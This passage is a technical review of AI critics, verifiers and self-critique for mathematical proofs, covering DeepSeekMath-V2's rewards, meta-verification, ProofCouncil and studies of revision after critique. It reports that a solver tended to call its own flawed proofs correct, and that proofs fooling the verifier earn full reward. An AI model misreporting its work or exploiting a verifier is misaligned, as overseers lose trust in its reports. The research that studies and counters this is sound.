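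Kong and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained one version of a 35-billion-parameter critic on its verdicts alone, and another on ratings from a meta-verifier that could consult expert notes on each proof. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the first version rejected 67.3 per cent of flawed proofs and the second rejected 72.1 per cent. The difference is at most four or five proofs, which is only weak evidence that rewarding reasons improves verdicts.

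Rewarding the critic's reasons hardly changed how often it rejected sound proofs. The two versions accepted 65.5 and 66.1 per cent of sound proofs, well below the 76.1 per cent accepted before training. The expert-labelled proofs were mostly flawed, which can teach a critic to expect flaws, and adding more of them lowered acceptance further, to 56.8 per cent. Kong and colleagues then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, and kept about 1,200 that two strong models accepted. After training on these as well, the critic accepted 81.4 per cent of sound proofs, while its rejection of flawed ones fell only from 79.8 to 77.0 per cent.

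### Rewarding the solver for admitting flaws

DeepSeekMath-V2 also has a solver, which Shao and colleagues trained with the verifier's scores. When they asked the solver to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score)

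The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-analysis score is (1 − |score the solver gives itself − verifier's score|) multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the self-analysis. This leads to the following rewards:

| Proof | Solver's self-analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Claims that the proof is correct | 0 |
| Failed | Admits the failure and identifies the flaw | 0.24 |
| Minor flaws | Claims that the proof is correct | 0.50 |
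| Minor flaws | Identifies the flaws accurately | 0.62 |
| Correct | Invents a minor flaw | 0.76 |
| Correct | Assesses the proof accurately | 1 |

A solver that accurately reports the flaws in its failed proof earns some reward, but much less than it would for a correct proof. It gains most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers. If it reports flaws in a correct proof, it loses 0.24 of its reward, which discourages it from inventing them. These incentives depend on the verifier's accuracy, because a flawed proof that the verifier mistakes for a correct one earns the full reward of 1.

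First Proof later adopted a scoring rule with a similar effect. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that incorrect solutions to First Proof's third set of problems could receive negative marks for correctness, while blank submissions and partial results presented as such received zero. The rule penalizes a system for taking up an expert's time with a wrong proof.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

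As the solver improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Experts labelled these proofs at first, with the verifier's analyses to help them. Shao and colleagues then automated the procedure:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports issues, the meta-verifier makes m separate checks. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm it.
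3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label.
4. If no analysis has a valid issue, the proof receives the label 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

Suppose the verifier writes eight analyses of the solution whose answer is 17. In four, it reports the double counting in step 3 and gives a score of 0. In another, it claims that step 2 should be 34 and also gives 0. In the remaining three, it finds no errors. The meta-verifier should confirm the first four analyses and reject the fifth. If k is 4 or less, the solution is then labeled 0, even though three analyses missed the error.

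This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they give no figure. The greatest risk is that all n analyses miss a flaw. The proof is then labelled 1, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it. More analyses reduce this risk only if they do not all miss the same flaws.

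### Repeated revision and the 64-proof search

The finished model can both write and criticise proofs, so at test time it revises its own work. In the simpler procedure, it writes a proof with a self-analysis, reads both, and writes a new version. It repeats this until it gives its latest proof a perfect score or has written eight versions. Revising across several responses mainly helps by giving the model more space. A single response can hold at most 128,000 tokens, and on hard problems the model often finds a flaw but has too little space left to fix it.

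The more expensive procedure is a search over many proofs:

1. The model writes 64 proofs of the problem and 64 analyses of each proof.
2. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each selected proof with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that report issues.
4. It writes one revised proof for each pair, up to 512 in total, and adds them to the pool.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until one proof passes all 64 checks or 16 rounds are over.

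Pairing a proof with several analyses makes the search less vulnerable to false issues. If one analysis contains the false claim that the 33 in step 2 should be 34, the revision based on it will probably be worse, but seven other revisions of the same proof don't use that analysis. Requiring 64 clean checks is a much stricter version of Huang and Yang's rule of five. A single persistent false issue can keep a sound proof from passing, although the search can still submit its highest-scoring proof at the end.

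Experts graded the proofs that the search ranked highest on three contests:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for university students | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human participant. DeepSeek's experts also graded it on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. It did better than Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. The scores for other models came from an earlier paper, so different people graded those models.

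The remaining results are scores from DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier. By these scores, the solver beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five categories of a private set of 91 problems, and its proofs of 31 shortlisted olympiad problems improved as the limit on revisions rose. Shao and colleagues had trained the solver to score well with this verifier, which gives the solver an advantage over models that had never encountered the verifier. The scores are also weak evidence of how good a mathematician would find the proofs.

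The expert grades are better evidence that the critic works on contest problems. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the unsolved ones, the model usually found real flaws in its own attempts. Meta-verification's contribution to these results is unknown because Shao and colleagues report no contest results for a model trained without it.

### A critic with a memory and a fresh critic

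When a proof goes through many revisions, a critic with a memory of its earlier reviews can check whether the solver has responded to them. The same memory may bias the critic, for example by leading it to accept a proof once the solver has dealt with every issue it listed. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger et al., 2026), a system for research problems, uses critics with and without this memory.

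In ProofCouncil, GPT-5.5 Pro writes the proof, and the same model criticises it in a separate conversation. The critic keeps its history for three rounds and is then reset. If a critic with a history accepts the proof, a fresh critic reads it without the earlier reviews or the solver's comments on the draft. ProofCouncil treats the problem as solved only if the fresh critic also accepts the proof and the solver has declared it ready. The fresh critic still sees the solver's working notes, so it is not fully independent.

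ProofCouncil took part in First Proof's second round, where referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. It submitted solutions to nine of the ten problems; technical errors prevented it from producing one for problem 6. Six of the nine fell into the first two categories, more than for any other system. On the same nine problems, a single request to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four, at about $12 per problem compared with $350 for ProofCouncil. The difference cannot all be credited to the critic, because ProofCouncil also consults other models and runs computations.

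The fresh critic was useful on problem 10, where it rejected all seven successive versions of the proof that the critic with a memory had accepted. The referees agreed with the fresh critic and asked for major revisions. This is one problem, and the seven versions were drafts of the same attempt, so it isn't clear how often the memory causes such mistakes. The fresh critic's record on sound proofs also matters, because a critic that rejected everything would have done just as well here.

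On problem 8, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected. The proof relied on a technical claim that it did not prove and its citations did not support. Abouzaid and colleagues describe this as a recurring fault in the AI solutions they collected, which explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones.

On problem 3, by contrast, the critic rejected every version, but the referees judged the final one correct up to minor revisions. If ProofCouncil had withheld everything its critic rejected, it would have lost one of its six successes. In a revision loop, false rejections can also lead the solver to change an argument that was already right.

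### Is checking an issue easier than finding it?

Meta-verification depends on the assumption that a reported issue is easier to check than to find. A critic looking for the error in the running example has to consider everything that could be wrong with four steps, while a reader checking the report about step 3 only has to see whether any number is in both counts, as 6 is. Shao and colleagues also claim that models need fewer examples to learn meta-verification than verification, but they publish no measurements to support either claim.

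The argument is strongest for issues that come with a counterexample or a calculation, and weaker when the critic says that a step lacks justification. The checker may have to supply the missing argument before it can dismiss that complaint, which can be as hard as solving the original problem. Confirming the complaint requires deciding whether a competent reader would need the argument. Strong critics are often wrong about this kind of issue, as GPT-5.5 was in Kong and colleagues' test, and a checker with equally strict standards would confirm many of the same complaints.

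Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer. They had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice questions, 64 for each of five tasks. Some answered directly, others first read two people's answers, and a third group also read two critiques of those answers. To account for the extra work behind each stage, the researchers also took votes among people who had read only the answers, with about the same total effort as one judgement in the third group. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

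| Task | Answering directly | After two answers | After two answers and two critiques | Vote after two answers, equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

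Accuracy rose at every stage, and people were generally at least as confident as before. But the gain over a vote with equal effort ranged from 0 to 4 points, and 4 points is less than three questions out of 64. The participants in the third group also had more to read, so they may have been better informed without their task being easier. Nobody had to decide whether a reported flaw was real, which is what a meta-verifier does.

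Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers and critiques from language models, on questions that were too hard for most participants. On an English test, people got 34 per cent right alone, 59 per cent after reading a small model's answers, and 67 per cent after also reading its critiques. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered the score to 64 per cent. The researchers also found that models acting as judges had notable limitations in criticising critiques. The study used models from the Qwen2.5 family, which is now old, so newer models may well do better.

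Some high agreement figures for automatic checkers come from easier tasks. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier nearly always agreed with experts, but it had the experts' notes on each proof. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three models from different companies had a record of the planted errors and judged whether a review had found each one. All three agreed in 93.5 per cent of cases. Comparing an issue with a known error is much easier than deciding whether the issue is real without such a record, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to do.

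A check helps less when the checker repeats the critic's mistakes. Suppose half of a critic's issues are real, and a checker confirms 90 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. Keeping only the confirmed issues raises precision from 50 to 82 per cent but discards a tenth of the real issues. Taking the majority of three independent checks would raise precision to 90 per cent. Now suppose the checker confirms 60 per cent of the false issues because it accepts the same bad arguments as the critic. Precision then reaches only 60 per cent, even with the majority of three checks.

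In Problem 8 from First Proof, finding the weak point of a faulty proof was easier than judging how serious it was. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model partly identified the critical passage as the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It changed its assessment to major revisions when given the human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved when given the referees' reports. A meta-verifier based on the same model could have confirmed that the issue existed and still accepted the proof as nearly correct.

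A checker can also share the solver's misunderstanding of the problem. Schmitt and colleagues tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from researchers and received reviews of 21 results. Two of these correctly solved easier problems than the researchers had meant. Another round of checking would probably not have helped, because the critic works from the same problem statement as the solver and tends to interpret it the same way. Only someone who knew what the researchers meant could detect the mismatch.

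## How improvement after critique is measured, and what has been found

A critic can identify real flaws without improving any answers, because the solver may not act on the critique or may make a new mistake while revising. Researchers therefore compare the solver's answers before and after revision, usually on problems with a known final answer.

### The accuracy formula

Each problem has one of four outcomes:

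- K (kept): the answer was right and is still right
- D (damage): the answer was right and is now wrong
- R (repair): the answer was wrong and is now right
- W (wrong): the answer was wrong and is still wrong, either because the solver kept it or because it made a miscorrection

If each letter stands for a share of all problems, the initial accuracy is K + D and the final accuracy is K + R. The difference between them is R − D, so:

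final accuracy = initial accuracy + repairs − damage

The formula does not include miscorrections. In the running example, revising 17 to 16 does not change accuracy, but revising 33 to 32 lowers it.

In many systems the solver revises only the solutions that the critic rejects. Repairs and damage then break down further:

- repairs = (1 − A) × d × s
- damage = A × f × h

Here A is the initial accuracy. The detection rate d is the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects, and s, the success after detection, is the share of those rejected solutions that end up right. The critic also rejects a share f of the right solutions, and a share h of those rejected solutions end up wrong.

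Suppose a critic rejects 60 per cent of wrong solutions and 10 per cent of right ones, and that half of the rejected solutions in each group switch from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The result depends heavily on how good the solver was to begin with:

| Initial accuracy | Repairs | Damage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 points | 2.5 points | 62.5% |
| 80% | 6 points | 4 points | 82% |
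| 90% | 3 points | 4.5 points | 88.5% |

A stronger solver has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to lose. With these rates, the critic helps any solver whose initial accuracy is below about 86 per cent and harms any solver above it. Real critics' rates vary from one solver to the next, but the calculation shows why a gain for a weak solver may not carry over to a strong one.

### What a fair test compares

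A test of critiques needs at least three comparisons:

- no revision, which is the accuracy of the first answers
- direct revision, the second attempt without a critique
- fresh attempts at equal compute, in which the solver answers the problem several times from scratch and the most common answer wins

A gain over no revision shows that the whole procedure helps, but the critique itself may have contributed little. Comparing the result with direct revision, in which the model revises without a critique, tests for this. Saunders and colleagues already used this control for summaries in 2022. Revision should also be compared with fresh attempts because critiques use extra computation. A solution, a critique and a revision take three model calls, which could instead produce three independent solutions.

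Self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent solutions, is a strong competitor to critique. Suppose a solver gets the correct answer to the counting problem, 33, in 60 per cent of its attempts and 17 in the rest. A majority of five attempts is then right 68 per cent of the time, without anyone looking for an error. But if the solver gets 33 in only 40 per cent of attempts, the vote is right 32 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes results worse on problems where the solver usually makes the same mistake, and a critic could be most valuable on those problems.

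Voting also requires answers short enough to compare. For proofs, the equivalent control is to generate many proofs and choose the best, as MathArena did when it tested models without Huang and Yang's pipeline.

### Early results on self-critique

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had each of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticise and revise its own output for up to four rounds, without additional training. The prompts included examples of good feedback, which pointed to a particular phrase and proposed a concrete change.

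The method worked well on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. When GPT-4 wrote dialogue replies, the judge preferred the revised reply 74.6 per cent of the time. The method barely improved scores on school mathematics, where GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1 per cent, ChatGPT rose from 74.8 to 75.0, and GPT-4 rose from 92.9 to 93.1.

The accuracy formula helps explain the difference. ChatGPT found no fault with 94 per cent of the mathematics solutions, although about 25 per cent of its answers were wrong. Even if all its objections were justified, it detected less than a quarter of its errors. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

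Madaan and colleagues also tested a version of direct revision on some tasks. In one, ChatGPT had to make programs run faster. It succeeded with 23.9 per cent of programs on the first try, 24.8 per cent after revising without feedback, 26.0 per cent after generic feedback such as "improve the efficiency of the code", and 27.5 per cent after specific feedback. Revision alone therefore accounted for a quarter of the total gain. The differences are small, but they are in the direction one would expect if specific criticism helps.

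In another comparison, people preferred the refined output to all four fresh outputs. This is encouraging, but it isn't quite a test at equal compute, because four rounds of feedback and revision can take nine model calls, while generating four fresh outputs takes four.

Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in programming and mathematics where their method failed to improve the output. In 33 per cent, the feedback gave the wrong location for the error, and in 61 per cent it suggested an unsuitable fix. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6 per cent.

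### When the reference answer decides when to stop

Other early papers reported large gains from self-critique on reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, mainly at Google DeepMind, 2023) traced some of these gains to the use of reference answers to decide when to stop. In the experiments it criticised, the researchers checked each answer against the reference answer and ran another round only if it was wrong.

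This procedure makes damage impossible, because the solver never gets a chance to change a right answer. Final accuracy therefore equals initial accuracy plus repairs, and cannot fall below initial accuracy. Each extra round also gives the solver another guess, and the procedure keeps any guess that happens to be right.

Huang and colleagues ran the same loop with and without the reference answer, for at most two rounds. The tests were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonSenseQA), and trivia questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

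| Model | Test | First answer | Stopping at the right answer | Two rounds without the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Combined facts | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | Combined facts | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

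Every score rises with the reference answer and falls without it. On the common-sense questions, blind guessing could produce a similar or larger rise. Each question has five options, so a solver whose first answer is wrong has four left, and two rounds of guessing among them would find the right one half the time. GPT-3.5 would go from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent without reading a critique, most of the way to the reported 89.7. GPT-4 would reach 91 per cent, above the actual result of 85.5.

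An outside check is legitimate if it would also be available in real use. A programmer usually has tests for the code, and Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback. The reference answer to a mathematics problem does not meet this condition, because anyone who already has it does not need the solver.

The strength of this negative result depends on the model. GPT-3.5 lost more than 30 points on common-sense questions, but it was prompted to find problems with its answer, which presupposes that there are some. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, lost between 20 and 32 points on mathematics over two rounds, depending on the prompt, even though none of its prompts presupposed an error. GPT-4-Turbo hardly changed when asked to verify its answer and explain, going from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent on mathematics, a difference of one question in a sample of 200. For the best models of 2023, the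 evidence that self-critique failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

Huang and colleagues also made the comparison at equal compute, using multi-agent debate. In this method, several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. With three copies of GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, it compares with voting as follows:

| Responses used | Debate | Vote among fresh answers |
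|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate clearly improved on the 76.7 per cent scored by a single answer, but showed no clear improvement over a vote among the same number of answers. A second round of debate added nothing, while adding three fresh answers to the vote raised its score by nearly 3 points.

Huang and colleagues' last objection is that the first prompt may not clearly state a requirement that the feedback step then checks. One task in *Self-Refine* is to write a text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, self-critique raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0 to 61.1 per cent. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage started at 81.8 per cent and self-critique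 lowered it to 75.1. The original gain had therefore come largely from clarifying the task.

### A closed-loop test

By 2025, many benchmarks for critics scored only the verdict. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge critiques from one such benchmark, CriticBench. The evaluators rated about a third of the critiques with a correct verdict as low quality, and some with a wrong verdict as good.

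Tang and colleagues therefore proposed a test they call closed-loop. The critic reads a problem and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The critic's score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. The test covers 2,093 problems from eight sets, five of mathematics problems and three of multiple-choice questions, mostly on science.

In the self-critique part, each model criticises its own first answers. In the cross-critique part, it criticises solutions from other models, about half of them right and half wrong, so a critic that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50 per cent. The researchers chose solutions that would be hard to judge. They took wrong solutions from the strongest model that had failed, since these tend to be detailed, and right solutions from the weakest model that had succeeded, since these often contain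 muddled steps.

The table gives the average percentage of right answers over the eight sets.

| Model | Solving directly | After self-critique | After criticising others' solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

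Five of the six models got worse when they criticised their own answers. The exception was o1-mini, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Tang and colleagues conclude that such models are much better critics.

The self-critique result only weakly supports this. Most of o1-mini's gain came from two sets where its first answers were unusually bad. It started at 20.1 per cent on a set of college mathematics, where the other models scored between 40 and 46, and at 68.1 on a set of science questions, where the others scored at least 86. Self-critique raised it to roughly the others' level on both. On the remaining six sets, o1-mini lost 2.9 points on average. It improved on all four of the other mathematics sets but fell by 23 and 28 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The other five models also scored lower on those two sets after self-critique,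 much as GPT-3.5 had on common-sense questions.

In cross-critique, every model beat the 50 per cent it would have got by changing nothing. But four of the six scored lower than when they solved the problems themselves, so their users would have done better to ask for a new solution. The model o1-mini scored about 6 points higher when it critiqued a solution it hadn't written than when it solved the problems directly, which is better evidence of its ability as a critic than beating 50 per cent.

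A closed-loop test gives no credit for a correct verdict with a useless critique, unless the critic also produces the right answer. The test therefore does not reliably separate criticism from problem-solving. A critic could write nonsense about step 2 of the counting problem, solve the whole problem again, and get full marks for answering 33. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and added a check to catch critics that start over. Because the critic writes its own correction, the test also does not show whether a different solver would have understood the critique and acted on it.

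### One solver and three critics

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, kept the solver fixed and changed the critic. The solver was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. It solved 100 olympiad problems once each, all with numerical answers, and got 52 right. Three critics then read the same 100 solutions without the reference answers:

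- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself, as a self-critic
- gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI
- Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems

If the critic rejected a solution, the solver read the critique and revised the solution once. Otherwise, the solver kept its first answer. Every critic reviewed the same solutions, so differences between the critics' results cannot come from luck in the solver's first attempts.

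| Outcome | Self-critique | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| – repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| – changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| – damaged | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| – left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |

With 100 problems, the counts go straight into the accuracy formula:

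- self-critique: 52 + 9 − 3 = 58
- gpt-oss-20b: 52 + 12 − 0 = 64
- Llama-3.1-8B: 52 + 0 − 0 = 52

The gain from gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance. If repairs and damage were equally likely, a 12-to-0 split in either direction would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. Self-critique may not have helped at all, because a split at least as uneven as its 9 to 3 would occur about 15 per cent of the time under the same assumption. The difference between 58 and 64 could also be due to chance (p = 0.238), and Tanveer does not claim that one critic led to better final answers than the other.

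Self-critique detected 85 per cent of errors, compared with 56 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Tyen and colleagues had attributed the failures of 2023 to poor detection, but here the critic that detected more errors produced fewer repairs. After a correct rejection, the solver reached the right answer 22 per cent of the time with self-critique and 44 per cent with gpt-oss-20b. Some of this gap may come from the problems rather than the critiques, because the self-critic rejected more of the wrong answers, possibly including answers to problems that the solver could not solve.

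The two critics differed most clearly in how often they rejected correct answers. The self-critic rejected 18, and gpt-oss-20b rejected only one of the same 18. In one geometry problem, the self-critic used a theorem about nine points on a circle to conclude that the solver had counted too many circles. In response, the solver replaced its correct answer, 17, with 7.

The solver acted on only three of the 18 false rejections, and all three ended in wrong answers. If it had acted on all 18 with the same result, self-critique would have left 52 + 9 − 18 = 43 correct answers. This calculation leaves out nine justified rejections that the solver also ignored. If it had acted on those too and repaired every one, the total would have been 52, the same as before self-critique. The low damage from self-critique is therefore weak evidence of the critiques' quality, since a solver that acted on more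 of them could have ended with fewer correct answers than it started with.

The study did not test direct revision or a vote among fresh answers. A first solution used 668 tokens on average, while the whole procedure used 2,207 with self-critique and 3,511 with gpt-oss-20b as the critic. The solver could have made about three or five attempts, respectively, with the same number of tokens. The study does not show whether a vote among five attempts would have beaten the score of 64. The weak critic doubled the number of tokens without changing the result.

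The set-up also limits the findings. Tanveer used one solver, one prompt, one round of revision and one kind of problem, and describes the study as a pilot. To stay within a provider's usage limits, Tanveer showed the critics only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could not see any earlier errors.

Sixteen per cent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, and the experiment counted them as acceptances. Tanveer notes that this can only lower the critic's measured detection rate. It can also hide false rejections, so the single false rejection recorded is also a minimum.

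The title attributes the difference to the critic's capability, but the experiment cannot establish this. The three critics come from different companies and differ in many ways besides how well they solve problems. A model may also judge its own work poorly because it repeats its own mistakes, whatever its general ability. Separating the two explanations would require several critics of different strength from the same model family.

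### What happens after an error is detected

Two other studies measured how often correction succeeded after an error was detected, and their results seem to conflict. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports that between 53 and 94 per cent of revisions after a detected error were still wrong. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), agents repaired 49 per cent of the errors they had correctly detected. Most of the difference comes from what the two groups counted.

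Nilayam and colleagues tested debate and self-critique with five models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4.1, on mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They counted an error as detected whenever an answer changed, rather than asking critics for a verdict. They therefore recorded no detection when a model noticed a flaw but kept its answer, and a detection followed by a failure when it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

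Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53 and 94 per cent of all changed answers ended up wrong. Eight of the combinations used debate and six used self-critique. For self-critique alone, the range was 65 to 89 per cent. The highest figures come from Llama-3.2-1B, which is far weaker than any model people would now use for such work. The Gemini model in the study ran with its extended reasoning switched off.

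Accuracy rises after critique whenever more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Changes from one wrong answer to another don't affect accuracy, however many there are. Nilayam and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that adding critics or rounds cannot raise expected accuracy as long as most changes end in wrong answers. In Tanveer's experiment, half of the changes that followed gpt-oss-20b's critiques ended in wrong answers, and accuracy still rose by 12 points.

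They also state that changes to answers that were already right made up less than 2 per cent of all changes, but the accuracy figures cast doubt on this. With self-critique on the science questions, GPT-4.1 changed 21.65 per cent of its answers, and 34 per cent of those changes led to a right answer. These repairs should have raised accuracy by about 7.4 points. Accuracy fell by 2 points, from 66.5 to 64.5, so changes from right to wrong must have lowered it by about 9.4 points, which is more than two in five of all changes. Answers that the scoring program could not read might explain part of the gap, but were too rare to explain all of it.

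Luo and colleagues studied terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and check their work by running it. In one task, an agent had to complete a machine-checkable proof that n + m = m + n. Its first version failed to compile, and the error message gave the line and the mismatched expression. The agent corrected that line, and the second version passed. The study is about detection and repair more generally, since no critic wrote a list of issues.

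Ten agents attempted 89 tasks three times each. For every attempt, three language models located the first point where the agent had a complete solution and recorded what its first checks had shown. On a sample of 20 attempts, these labels matched human ones between 77 and 87 per cent of the time. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point and ran the official test on the result. Averaged over the ten agents:

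- 32 per cent of first complete solutions were right
- the first checks exposed an error in 61 per cent of the wrong solutions
- when the checks reported an error, the solution was in fact wrong 93 per cent of the time
- when they reported no error, the solution was right only 52 per cent of the time
- the agents eventually repaired 49 per cent of the errors that their first checks had correctly exposed
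- 57 per cent of final solutions were right

A gain of 25 points is much larger than any in the studies of written self-critique. A compiler or a failed test gives the agent new information, which rereading its own argument does not. The starting point is also lower than in a test of written answers, because the agent's first complete solution is often a draft that it still plans to test. Part of the gain therefore comes from ordinary work on an unfinished task.

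Agents differed widely, which the averages don't show. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, detected 70 per cent of its errors but repaired only 24 per cent of those it detected. GPT-5.5 detected 50 per cent and repaired 75 per cent of those. A plausible reason is that a strong agent's first solution has fewer obvious faults, so the remaining errors are harder to detect, while its greater skill helps it fix the ones it finds.

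For GPT-5.5, at least 10 points of the 29-point rise in accuracy must have come from errors that the first checks did not expose and that the agent repaired later. It started at 49.2 per cent, so 50.8 per cent of its solutions were wrong. Multiplying that share by the detection rate and the success rate after detection accounts for only 19 points.

Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen models on a stronger model's checks and repairs, and final accuracy rose by 12.7 points on average. Using the accuracy formula, they attributed 5.5 points of this gain to better first solutions and 7.2 to a larger difference between the wrong answers fixed and the right answers broken.

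Tanveer's counts make it possible to apply both groups' measures to the same experiment:

| Measure | Self-critique | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers that ended up wrong, as in Nilayam and colleagues | 26 of 35 (74%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Correctly detected errors that ended up repaired, as in Luo and colleagues | 9 of 41 (22%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |

gpt-oss-20b falls just below the range of 53 to 94 per cent on the first measure and comes close to the terminal agents' 49 per cent on the second. The two percentages in a column need not add up to 100, because their denominators differ. The first measure excludes every answer that the solver left unchanged and includes right answers that it made wrong. The second counts a wrong answer left unchanged as a failure and excludes right answers made wrong. The terminal agents could also keep checking and repairing their work until they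 finished the task, while Tanveer's solver could revise only once.

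## What makes feedback usable by the model that revises

Even with the better of Tanveer's critics, the solver repaired fewer than half of the errors the critic correctly detected. Some critiques may have been vague or partly wrong. The solver may also have ignored good critiques or been unable to carry them out.

### Accurate, complete and constructive feedback

Feedback is accurate if every issue it lists is real and every correction is right. It is complete if it covers every flaw that needs correcting, and constructive if its suggestions explain how to fix those flaws. Accuracy corresponds to issue precision, and completeness corresponds to issue recall.

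In the running example, this critique has all three properties: "Step 3 counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice. Subtract 16 from 83, then redo step 4." A solver that follows it gets 67 and then 33, the right answer. The critique can fail in three ways:

- Inaccurate: "Step 3 counts the 17 multiples of 6 twice. Subtract 17 from 83, then redo step 4." The diagnosis is right but the number is wrong, and the solver ends up with 34.
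- Incomplete: this needs a solution with a second flaw, so suppose step 2 had said 32 instead of 33. The sum in step 3 is then 82. A critique that mentions only the double counting leads the solver to 66 and again to 34.
- Not constructive: "The total in step 3 is wrong." This is true, and it covers the only flaw, but a solver that responds by checking the addition will get 83 again.

A critique can be useful without suggesting a fix, as Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline shows. A strong solver may need to know only where the flaw is and why it is a flaw. Suggested fixes can also be wrong, which was the most common problem in the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined.

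### Hints, methods and disclosed answers

Suggestions differ in how much of the work they leave to the solver:

- a hint: "Is any number in both counts?"
- a suggested method: "Subtract the number of multiples of 6 from the sum."
- a disclosed answer: "The answer should be 33."

Feedback that reveals the correct answer is fine for someone who just wants that answer, but in a test of reasoning it is a confound. If the critic says the answer is 33 rather than 17, the solver can copy 33 without understanding what was wrong with 17. The score then reflects what the critic knew, or what the tester told the critic.

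The boundary between giving a hint and giving the answer isn't sharp. "Subtract 16 from 83, then redo step 4" doesn't contain the answer, but it leaves the solver only two subtractions to do. The question's format also matters, because "wrong" rules out one option on a four-option question but gives away the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### Damaging critiques one property at a time

Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, tested the three properties separately, using critiques of video captions. A model drafted a detailed caption for a short video, and a trained annotator wrote a critique listing what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model then revised the caption. If errors remained, the annotator improved the critique and the model tried again.

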